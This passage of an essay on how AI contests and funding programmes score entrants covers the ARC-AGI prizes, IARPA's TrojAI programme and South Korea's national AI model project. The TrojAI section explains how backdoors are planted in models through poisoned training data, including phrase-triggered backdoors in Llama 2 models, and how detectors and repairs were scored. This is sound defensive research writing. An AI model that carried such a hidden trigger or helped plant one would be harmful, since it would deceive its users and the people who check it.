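The limit also affects what entrants spend their time on. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, running for twelve hours on four graphics processors. It used a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. To fit the model onto the contest's hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. This work is valuable because it lets capable AI run on less hardware, but it has little to do with new ideas about reasoning. Frieder attributes the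 result to many complementary choices rather than any single one, much as the Netflix winners got their last few points from hundreds of models.

### Why the organisers keep replacing the test

The original ARC contests did not divide their hidden data as Netflix had. The organisers used the same 100 private puzzles for both the leaderboard and the final ranking in every contest from 2020 to 2024. They estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. Each score revealed very little, but together the scores let teams tune their entries to the hidden puzzles without seeing them. The puzzles were also easier to solve by brute force than Chollet had intended. The best entry of 2020 solved 20 percent of them, but that year's entries solved 49 percent between them, and nearly all the successful entries used some form of exhaustive search.

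For ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the first version in 2025, the organisers wrote harder puzzles that combine several rules and tested them on 407 people. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. The claim that humans can solve all of the puzzles is based on this, although the testers failed on about a third of the grids they attempted. The organisers also adopted the two-part design, with 120 puzzles for the leaderboard and a separate 120 for the final ranking.

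A list of 2025 high scores published by ARC Prize suggests that the second set was needed. The scores probably come from the leaderboard puzzles, since entrants saw no other scores before the contest closed. MindsAI has 15.42 percent on the list and Guillermo Barbadillo has 11.94. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives their scores in the final ranking as 12.64 and 6.53. Barbadillo's drop is equivalent to solving about 14 of 120 puzzles on one set and 8 on the other, a difference that luck could easily explain. With so few puzzles, separate sets cannot make the final ranking precise, but they do stop a team from being paid for a lucky leaderboard score.

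Even when the test puzzles are kept secret, a model can benefit from practising on the public ones, because the two sets are similar. When the organisers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it referred to the number 3 as green and the number 6 as magenta in its written reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers concluded that the model had seen a great deal of ARC data in training. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether developers had included such data deliberately, or how much it had raised the scores.

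ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, therefore has a new format. The system plays unfamiliar video games without being told the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing for the first time. At launch, the best commercial models scored 0.26 percent (ARC Prize, 2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The lower score is from the organisers' standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score is from a set-up that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves, and it cost less to run. Neither result was dishonest, but a contract with a pass mark of 85 percent would have paid out under only one of the set-ups. Such a contract has to specify the software around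 the model as well as the test.

### The 2026 results

No one won the ARC-AGI-2 prize until December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25 percent on the private puzzles, and that three other teams also passed 85 percent. The top contest score a year earlier was 24.03 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent, though some commercial models scored higher on that test outside the contest. In the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent, but Astra scored 100 percent when its reasoning was preserved.

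It is unclear how much of the jump from 24 to 91 percent the prize caused. Entrants in 2026 could start from much better free language models than those of 2025, and the developers of those models were not working for the ARC Prize. In January, Chollet and colleagues wrote that getting from the current methods to 85 percent was mainly a matter of engineering. In March, The Decoder, a trade publication, described the first two versions of the test as "effectively saturated", largely because of software built around commercial models. But Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the 2026 public leaderboard. It beat the previous year's winning score without using a large language model, so at least some of the progress came from better methods for solving the puzzles.

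### What the sponsors got for their money

Netflix wanted better recommendations, and it got two useful models in the first year. Two years later, it paid a million dollars for a more accurate blend of models that it did not use. It also got publicity and a great deal of public research on recommendation, which helped its competitors as much as it helped Netflix.

The ARC Prize's stated goals are to bring more researchers to new ideas, share progress openly and speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. It has clearly met the goal of openness, because its rules required it. The 2024 contest also helped to spread test-time training, in which a model adjusts to each puzzle's examples before it answers. MindsAI had pioneered the technique for these puzzles and kept its own version secret, but the 2024 winners published theirs, and the 2025 winners built on it. It is much less certain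 that a score of 91 percent brings general intelligence closer. The organisers are preparing another test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027 to see whether systems can come up with new ideas. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, beating a test is a normal step in the research, but the sponsor has still paid for a score that it no longer considers sufficient evidence of what it wants.

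### Is a prize safer than a grant?

Supporters of prizes argue that a sponsor takes less risk than with a grant because it pays only for success. The ARC Prize's first two years support this, since nobody reached 85 percent and the foundation kept $600,000 in 2024 and $700,000 in 2025 that a grant-maker would already have spent. Netflix paid about $1.1 million in total, and thousands of teams worked on its problem, many of them for years.

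But a sponsor can only be sure that it is paying for a score. Netflix's contest succeeded by its own rules, but the company did not want most of what it had bought. A grant officer who noticed in 2008 that customers were moving to streaming could have redirected the work, whereas Netflix had publicly committed to paying for better predictions of star ratings.

Besides the prize money, the organisers of ARC-AGI-2 paid human testers $115 to $150 a session, or about $59,000 to $77,000 for 515 sessions, plus a bonus for each correct answer. The Netflix Prize created a privacy problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some of the customers in the published data by comparing it with public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

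The risk that a sponsor avoids also falls on the entrants. The Ensemble matched the winning score and received nothing. Nearly all of the 8,466 teams in the two ARC contests of 2026 were unpaid. People can accept such odds if they have an employer behind them, like the AT&T researchers and the 2025 ARC winners from the chipmaker NVIDIA, or if they treat the contest as a hobby. A laboratory that needs salaries and equipment for three years before it has anything to test can't enter. Prizes therefore suit problems that many people can attempt at low cost, as they could in both contests.

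Both sponsors also offered money for work that fell short of the pass mark. Netflix had its progress prizes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, that contest guarantees $75,000 for the best final scores and another $75,000 for the leaders at two earlier dates, provided they publish their code by then. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, in a version from before the launch, promised $425,000 to the top scorer in the contest's last year even if nobody reached 85 percent. ARC Prize also gives prizes for papers, which judges choose for their ideas. In 2025 the best paper earned $50,000, twice the prize for the best score. Its author, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, had built a tiny model that solved just 8 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far below the pass mark.

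## IARPA's programme to detect hidden backdoors in AI models

IARPA's TrojAI programme set score targets for a safety tool, whereas machine translation contracts and puzzle prizes reward AI systems for being more capable. It also left an unusually full record of how the scoring worked. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into an AI model, set off by a particular input called the trigger. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals it issued with IARPA, gives the example of a model that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. An attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model still reads ordinary signs correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the backdoor, but anyone can make the car run a stop sign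 by putting a sticky note on the sign.

People who use AI often get their models from vendors or public websites and cannot check the training data. IARPA therefore wanted software, called a detector, that inspects a finished model and gives the probability that it has a backdoor. The detector can examine all the numbers inside the model and run it on ordinary inputs, but it gets no example of the trigger.

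The research teams settled on two main methods, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave.

The testers know the correct answers in this task, unlike in most safety research, because they build the models and insert the backdoors themselves. They trained 19,264 models over the whole programme, about half of them with backdoors.

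### What the score decided

The Army Research Office planned two years of work, a base year and an option year. Money for the second year depended on "satisfactory performance" and on available funds, but the announcement did not specify a satisfactory score. It did set a numerical goal for each stage of the research, which was to get halfway from random guessing to perfect detection. A harder stage could begin once that goal was met.

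All the funded teams moved from stage to stage together. IARPA told them in the announcement that they were not competing with each other, planned weekly calls, and wanted them to publish their code. A group could even win funding for work that helped the others detect backdoors but did not detect them itself.

A team that reached the pass mark therefore moved on to a harder problem and was not directly paid for it. Teams had less reason to cheat than under a go/no-go test, since cheating past a stage would only bring harder models sooner. Some pressure remained, because performance counted towards the second year's funding and a public leaderboard listed every team's results by name.

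TrojAI lasted well beyond the two years. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists four main contractors: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International.

### How the sealed test worked

DARPA had let its translation teams keep the test material and run their own software on it. In TrojAI, NIST ran each team's software on test models that the team never saw.

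According to NIST's *Submission* page, a team packs its detector, with everything it needs to run, into a single file called a container and shares it with NIST. NIST's server copies the container to a virtual machine with no network connection and runs it on one model at a time. The detector gives one probability for each model, and NIST posts the average score on the leaderboard. If the detector crashes or runs out of time, NIST records 0.5 for the models it missed. NIST also suppresses the messages the detector would normally print as it runs, because a team could use them to extract details of the secret models.

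Reese and colleagues explain that with copies of the test models, researchers could have examined the suspicious ones and worked out the answers by hand, but IARPA wanted a tool that works without an expert watching it. The sealed test made more work for the teams because their software had to run unattended on someone else's machine, and research software often runs only with its author at hand to fix problems. NIST set up a second server with a few public models so that teams could find such problems before the real test.

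NIST divided the models for most rounds into three sets. In the first round, it published 1,000 models for training, with the answers. It kept 100 for the leaderboard test and another 100 as a holdout set, a second sealed test that it rarely used. Teams could submit to the leaderboard test roughly every twelve hours. Over many submissions, a team could tune its detector to the secret models in that test, as entrants could in the early ARC contests. The holdout set can reveal this because the detector should do worse on models it wasn't tuned to.

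### Passing by claiming less confidence

At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, also called the log score. For each model,

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it does not, p is the probability the detector gave that the model has a backdoor, and ln is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero, so the loss is −ln of the probability the detector gave to the right answer. The score is the average loss over all models, and lower is better.

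A detector that outputs 0.5 for every model has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, and a perfect one has a loss of zero. NIST set the pass mark for the first round at a loss below 0.3465, about half the loss from guessing. For possible later stages in which only 2 percent of models would have backdoors, the announcement gave a target of 0.049, half the guessing score of 0.098.

The Army Research Office chose cross-entropy because it is a "proper scoring rule", meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a detector is right 80 percent of the time, its expected loss is 0.50 when it outputs 80 percent confidence and 0.93 when it outputs 99 percent.

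The early detectors were often right about whether a model had a backdoor, but they were overconfident, giving probabilities that were too extreme. The table illustrates this with a detector that gives the right yes-or-no answer on 90 of 100 models and always reports the same confidence.

| Confidence claimed | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Average loss | Below 0.3465? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
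| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.69 | No |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.47 | No |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.44 | No |

A detector that is right nine times out of ten scores no better than random guessing if it reports 99.9 percent confidence each time. It passes if it reports between about 83 and 95 percent. Teams quickly learned to clip their probabilities, for example by replacing everything above 0.9 with 0.9 and everything below 0.1 with 0.1. Reese and colleagues report that the teams spent significant time on such adjustments.

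It is debatable whether clipping was gaming, but it was not cheating. A detector that reports 99 percent confidence but is wrong one time in ten misleads a buyer, and clipping makes the reported confidence more accurate. The announcement had asked for accurate probabilities, so in that sense the teams improved what IARPA had said it wanted. But clipping takes only a line or two of code and does not help find a backdoor that the detector had missed. It also could not replace detection, because a detector that reports the same confidence for every model must get about 89 percent of its answers right to pass, even if that confidence is set at the best level.

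Errors in the answer key gave teams another reason for caution. Some models that the testers had left clean had a weakness anyway, a shortcut learned from their training data that worked much like a planted trigger. A detector that flagged such a model had arguably found something real, but it lost points, and far more if it was confident. False alarms of this kind had been expected since the announcement. In October 2020 NIST moved on to a third round, partly because of concern about false alarms in the second round's models, according to TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020). The new models had the same design, but NIST added adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately misleading inputs so that it learns to resist them.

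### From probabilities to rankings

IARPA eventually made a different measure, ROC-AUC, the main one. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of backdoors caught against the share of false alarms as the threshold for raising an alarm changes. The area has a simpler meaning:

ROC-AUC = the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher probability than a random clean one

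Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Halving all the probabilities wouldn't change this score, because only their order matters, and clipping them wouldn't improve it.

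A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In one of the later rounds, on software that identifies malicious programs, a detector from the International Computer Science Institute had a ROC-AUC of 0.72, clearly better than guessing. Its cross-entropy was 0.97, much worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which tests a simple form of weight analysis on TrojAI's models, calls cross-entropy the strictly more difficult measure.

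Reese and colleagues defend the change by saying it let the programme concentrate on telling backdoored models from clean ones. That is reasonable for research, since someone can adjust a good detector's probabilities later. But a buyer with a single model to check also needs a threshold for deciding whether it is backdoored, which ROC-AUC doesn't provide. For example, a detector that gives every backdoored model a probability of 0.02 and every clean one 0.01 has a perfect ROC-AUC.

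ROC-AUC also does not depend on how rare backdoors are. The announcement had suggested later stages in which only 2 percent of models would have a backdoor, but about half of all the models the testers built had one. A detector that is right 90 percent of the time on both backdoored and clean models would have the same ROC-AUC at either rate. Among 1,000 models, 20 of them backdoored, it would catch 18 and raise 98 false alarms, so only about 16 percent of its alarms would be real. If 500 of the models were backdoored, 90 percent of its alarms would be real.

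### Did the teams overfit?

Soon after the first round, NIST ran the five entries that had passed the main test, which came from four teams, on the 100 holdout models. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), NIST's message to the entrants, lists the results.

| Entry | Cross-entropy on holdout set | 95% margin of error | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, first entry | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.97 |
| IceTorch, second entry | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.97 |
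| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.92 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.90 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.89 |

Two of the four teams missed the pass mark of 0.3465 on models they had not been tested on before. NIST still concluded that the entrants as a group had not overfitted, because several entries passed again. Given the margins of error, chance could explain both failures, as well as Perspecta's pass. Some decline in performance was also to be expected, since NIST had picked entries that had just done well. The holdout set's 100 models were enough to reveal gross overfitting but too few to determine whether a particular team deserved to pass.

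The testers later studied the fourth round more fully by running teams' successive submissions on the training, test and holdout models. The clearest results came from a team made up of Perspecta, Purdue University and Rutgers University. After a poor start, three of its submissions did very well on the training models but badly on the sealed test and holdout models, which is typical of overfitting to the public data. Its next submission scored worse on the training models but better on both sealed sets, and the team passed.

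In the examples they checked, the testers did not find that teams scored significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The limits on submissions and on what the detectors could report back seem to have worked, although teams could resubmit about twice a day.

The same study found that once a team had passed, it tended to submit more experimental methods and often scored worse. The fixed pass mark left room for research because teams had little to gain from going further below 0.3465. A pure ranking would have given them a reason to keep refining their best detectors.

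### Detectors that worked in one round only

Separate test and holdout sets protect against tuning to particular models, but within each round NIST made both sets the same way. To find out whether the detectors had learned anything more general, the testers ran detectors from each of the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds involved image classifiers, so the basic task was the same. The biggest change came in the fourth round, when NIST introduced subtler triggers, several triggers in one model and triggers that worked only under certain conditions, as announced to entrants in *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020).

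The detectors often failed outside their own round. Arm's team, with the University of California San Diego, did well on the third round's models but poorly on those of the second and fourth. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well on that round's models but not on those of the earlier two. Perspecta's team improved over time. None of its third-round detectors performed adequately on the fourth round's models, but some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round's and reasonably on the third's. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, which is fair for Perspecta's team but gives little information about the others.

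These failures could happen without dishonesty or bad luck, because the teams were working to pass the stage IARPA had set. IARPA had accepted in its announcement that each stage would probably need new solutions. A later analysis found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the testers had trained the models, which a buyer of an unknown model would not know. NIST warned on its *Results* page that a score reflected a detector's performance only on the dataset used, not its general quality.

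A funder who wanted a general tool could have required each new detector to pass tests on the older models too. NIST had kept the detectors as containers, so this would have been technically simple for rounds that used the same kind of model, though it would have taken a lot of computing time. It would not have worked across the whole programme, because a detector for image classifiers cannot examine a language model without major changes.

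The stored models may prove more valuable than any of the detectors. Reese told SIGNAL Media, in *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, that TrojAI's data had become something of a standard for research on such attacks. For example, he said, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, who were not part of the programme, had used the data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models. The teams and testers had also published more than 150 papers. As with DARPA's common task method, much of this benefit did not depend on a pass mark.

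### Perfect scores on strong backdoors

By 2024 the programme covered large language models. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* page describes a test of 12 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Six had backdoors that made the model answer a certain word or phrase with a fixed response. Four teams achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning they ranked every backdoored model above every clean one.

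Pure guessing would produce a perfect score about once in 924 tries, since there are 924 ways to choose six models out of 12 and only one puts all six backdoored models on top. A good but imperfect detector, with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9, would get a perfect score on a test this small about one time in five if its outputs follow a bell curve. Its developers could also try more than once, and this round had no holdout set to check the result.

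The choice of test models mattered even more. NIST included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95 percent of the time. This kept the labels reliable, since a backdoor that hardly works is difficult to tell from no backdoor. But a real attacker might accept a much lower success rate. If a trigger works 20 percent of the time and the attacker can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 89 percent. A weaker backdoor may also need fewer poisoned training examples, which makes it harder to notice.

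The testers therefore took the four detectors with perfect leaderboard scores and ran them on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out because their backdoors were too weak. The results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly the level of guessing. With so few models, the size of each drop is uncertain, but the test still revealed large differences that the leaderboard had not shown.

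Weak backdoors did not always sharply lower detectors' scores. The testers had run the same experiment on a 2023 round with models that answer questions about a text, using every detector the teams had submitted. The weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, whereas NIST had originally required more than 0.75. The typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. A funder could have found out which round's scores would hold up only by testing the detectors on backdoors that the teams had not prepared for.

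### Scoring the removal of a backdoor

In the second phase, IARPA also asked the teams to repair models. A repair has to remove the backdoor and leave the model useful, and a score that measured only one of these would be easy to satisfy. Deleting most of a model's contents would certainly disable its backdoor, and leaving the model alone would certainly preserve its abilities. The programme combined the two goals in a measure called fidelity:

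fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

Attack success is the share of attempts in which the trigger works. If a repair cuts it from 80 to 20 percent, the first part of the formula is 60/80, or 0.75. If accuracy on ordinary inputs falls from 60 to 54 percent, the second part is 54/60, or 0.9, and the fidelity is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. Because the formula multiplies the parts, a repair that fails completely on either scores zero, whereas it could still score 0.5 under a simple average.

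For language models, the testers measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects with four possible answers to each question. On a late-2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, one entry from an SRI team cut attack success to 40.5 percent, the lowest listed, but its repaired models got only 25 percent on MMLU, which is what they would get by guessing. The formula was meant to catch such cases, and the entry's fidelity was 0.30. The top entry left attack success at 66 percent and kept MMLU at 58 percent, for a fidelity of 0.52.

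One weakness of the fidelity formula would matter if funding depended on it. A repair can destroy everything the model knew along with the backdoor and still get a score well above zero, because the model would get about 25 percent on MMLU by guessing. If it scored 59 percent before the repair, roughly the best level on that leaderboard, it would keep 25/59 of its accuracy, and the repair would have a fidelity of 0.42. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both MMLU scores would fix this.

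The other weakness comes from clean models, which the testers included because a user may not know whether a model needs repair. For these, the formula sets the first part to 1, so a method that leaves a clean model alone gets full marks. This is the right score for each clean model, but it raises the average. The MMLU figures on the leaderboard imply that 12 of the 21 test models had backdoors and nine were clean. A method that did nothing would then score 9/21, or 0.43. Three of the seven entries listed scored less than that, and the best scored 0.09 more. A funder who set the pass mark at 0.4, thinking that this required a method to be 40 percent effective, would have paid for software that returned every model unchanged.

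## South Korea's national AI model project

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT uses a composite score that adds together benchmark results, experts' marks and users' ratings, each with a fixed weight. Unlike TrojAI's repair score, which multiplied two automatic measurements, it includes human judgments. The total largely determines which companies keep their state-funded computing power.

The ministry launched the project in June 2025 to give the country its own foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular jobs. It wanted them to reach at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and the start-up Upstage. It planned to drop one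 team about every six months until two were left.

The government supports the teams mostly with computing power, training data and help recruiting researchers, rather than cash. In the third stage, each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for six months. Renting them would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*.

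An eliminated team keeps its model but loses the processors. In an interview after the second evaluation, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung declined to promise the loser any help beyond the programmes open to everyone (안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*). The loser's reputation suffers too, because the Korean press treats the contest as the selection of a national team. Ryu later admitted that it had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated" (Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

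### The first evaluation and the meaning of "independent"

In January 2026 the ministry gave teams up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' marks and 25 for users' ratings. LG AI Research came first in all three parts, with 33.6, 31.6 and a full 25 points. Half of the benchmark points came from international tests that all the teams took and a quarter from Korean tests. The last quarter came from tests that differed from team to team, and both LG and Upstage got full marks on those.

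NC AI was eliminated because of its score. Naver Cloud scored in the top four, which would have kept it in, but the ministry removed it for breaking the rule on independent development. Naver's model turned images into numbers for its language model using a vision encoder from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Naver had kept the weights that Alibaba had trained. Naver replied that the encoder was a standard component that it had chosen for compatibility and could replace, and that it had built the core of the model itself.

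The ministry accepted the use of published designs, which almost every developer borrows, but objected to the reuse of trained weights. It wanted any team that adopted someone else's design to train the weights itself from scratch. The original call had excluded models made by fine-tuning a foreign one, but it was unclear about models that reused only a single part.

Other teams also faced accusations. The head of another start-up claimed that Upstage had derived its model from a Chinese one, because the numbers in one type of layer were very similar. Numbers in that type of layer tend to be similar even in unrelated models, and the accuser apologised after Upstage opened its training records to outside experts. Critics pointed out that SK Telecom's code for running its model resembled code from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the ministry let the team continue.

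The independence rule was meant to secure benefits that a benchmark can't measure. If a foreign company changes a component's licence or stops maintaining it, a Korean developer that trained its own version can carry on. The developer can also retrain the component and knows what data went into it, which matters for military and government use. The rule also blocked the easiest way to win, which was to download one of several strong, free Chinese models, tune it slightly and submit it as the team's own. The score would have been real, but the ministry would have paid for a model-building ability that the team did not have.

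Naver's case was much milder. It had reused one component in a model that was otherwise its own, and the ministry used its judgement to settle the dispute after the teams had finished their work. With two teams eliminated instead of one, the ministry then opened an extra place. This change to the original rules drew criticism, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Naver Cloud and NC AI did not want to compete again. In February the place went to Motif Technologies, a small company that had not been among the original five.

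### The second evaluation

The ministry kept the weights of 40, 35 and 25 for the second evaluation but changed what they covered. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now accounted for 25 of the benchmark points. Artificial Analysis, a private firm in San Francisco, runs the tests itself instead of relying on developers' figures. The version used combined nine tests, weighted 34 percent on agent tasks (multi-step tasks done with software tools), 24 percent each on coding and scientific reasoning, and 18 percent on general ability.

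The other 15 benchmark points came from Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA), which tested mathematics, knowledge, long-text understanding, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. Ten outside experts gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for expected impact. In the user evaluation, 49 heads of AI start-ups gave up to 15 points and 185 members of the public gave up to 10.

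Motif's model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif had been eliminated. Two days later it published the highest and average scores for each part of the evaluation, which 서 (2026) lists in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. The ministry released the rest of the scores on 27 August, after Motif objected.

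| Part | Maximum | Best score | Average | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 (Motif) | 9.48 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) | 13.05 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.5 (LG) | 28.75 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads | 15 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) | 10.53 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.6 (LG) | 7.03 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) | 68.8 | 65.8 |

Upstage had 69.9 points in total and LG had 69.0. Motif was first on the index and last on everything else.

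### How a 16-point lead became four points

Motif complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The published scores fit a simple conversion:

points = 25 × index score / 100

유 (2026) reports in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* that Motif's exact index score was 47.4. The formula converts this to 11.85 points, which rounds to the published 11.9. LG's score of 31 converts to 7.75 points, so Motif leads by 4.1 points.

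This conversion does not in itself favour the weaker teams, because a gap of 16 percent of the index scale becomes a gap of 16 percent of the available points. Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, nevertheless defended it as a correction in a ZDNet Korea column, *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026). He argued that nobody knows what a given difference on the index means in practice, so a funder should not carry the full difference over into its scores. This is a good reason to give the index a low weight, but the formula doesn't correct for the uncertainty.

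Motif could have made a better complaint, that more than nine of the 25 points for the index were out of everyone's reach. The best model in the world scored 63 on the index at the time, which would have earned 15.75 points. On the NIA benchmark, by contrast, even the lowest team got 12.7 of 15. On the index, the ministry could instead have given the full 25 points for matching the world's best model or the best entrant. The table shows what would have happened if everything else had stayed the same.

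| Full 25 points for | Motif | LG | Motif's lead on the index | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An index score of 100 (fits the published points) | 11.9 | 7.8 | 4.1 | LG ahead by 3.2 |
| Matching the world's best model (63) | 18.8 | 12.3 | 6.5 | LG ahead by 0.8 |
| Matching the best entrant (47.4) | 25.0 | 16.4 | 8.6 | Motif ahead by 1.3 |

SK Telecom and Upstage stay ahead of both LG and Motif under every conversion. Under the last one, however, Motif survives and LG is eliminated, even though the index still counts for 25 points and every model performs the same. The second conversion is the closest to the project's stated aim of catching up with the leading models, and Motif would still have lost under it, by less than a point.

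### Which part decided the result

The official explanations of Motif's defeat seem to contradict each other. Ryu said no single part was decisive and the public's ratings did not change the outcome, but Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that users had decided it.

The scores support both. Motif led LG by 4.0 points on all the benchmarks combined, but it scored 2.4 points lower than LG with the experts and, the totals imply, 4.8 points lower with the users. Motif would still have finished last, by 1.3 points, if only the public's ratings had been excluded, but it would have beaten LG by 1.6 points if both user groups' ratings had been.

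The users' scores therefore affected the ranking more than the experts' did, although the experts had 35 points to give and the users only 25. A part of a composite score affects the ranking only as much as it separates the teams. The experts' totals for the four teams were within 2.4 points of each other, while the users' totals differed by up to 5. The NIA benchmark, the only part that tested Korean and safety directly, was worth 15 points but hardly affected the result, because the best and worst teams were only 0.7 points apart.

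The margins were also small for the number of people judging. If the 49 start-up heads' marks for a team typically differed from their average by 3 points out of 15, that average would have a typical error of about 0.4 points. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG finished 0.7 and 0.9 points apart, so a different group of judges could easily have put them in another order. Motif's 3.2-point deficit was larger, but it came mostly from users' impressions of a service, which depend on the interface and connected tools as well as the model. Motif asked whether the users had known whose model they were trying, since a familiar brand could have influenced them.

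### Had Motif tuned its model to the index?

Motif's rivals complained in turn about its work with AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak areas and sells data to improve them. AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Two were part of the Artificial Analysis index and a third had been part of an earlier version, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*. The Korean industry calls such targeted preparation "benchmaxing". In July, AfterQuery had reportedly offered its services to other teams in the contest.

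Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, answered that AfterQuery sells many kinds of data for training agents, and that a generally useful model needs such data. He said that if the model gets better at agent tasks, its score on agent tests naturally goes up.

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The ministry did not count the suspicion against Motif. The finding makes cheating with leaked answers unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against practice on tasks that merely resemble the test. Such practice breaks no rule, and it may improve the model in general or mainly on that kind of task.

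Motif's last place on the NIA benchmark and with users doesn't necessarily mean that the index overstated how good its model was. The index tests only English text and gives the most weight to agents and coding, whereas the NIA benchmark covers Korean and safety, so an honestly trained model could do well on the index and less well on the NIA benchmark. Motif was also only 0.7 points behind the leader on the NIA benchmark. In *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026), an unnamed rival says that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the work with AfterQuery. Those scores would show how much the data raised the index score, but only a comparison on new agent tasks could show whether the improvement was general.

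### The objection

Motif accepted the result at first but filed an objection nine days later. It said it did not want its place back and would not take part in the third stage, whatever the outcome. It asked for the detailed scores, the reasons behind the experts' marks and a reassessment.

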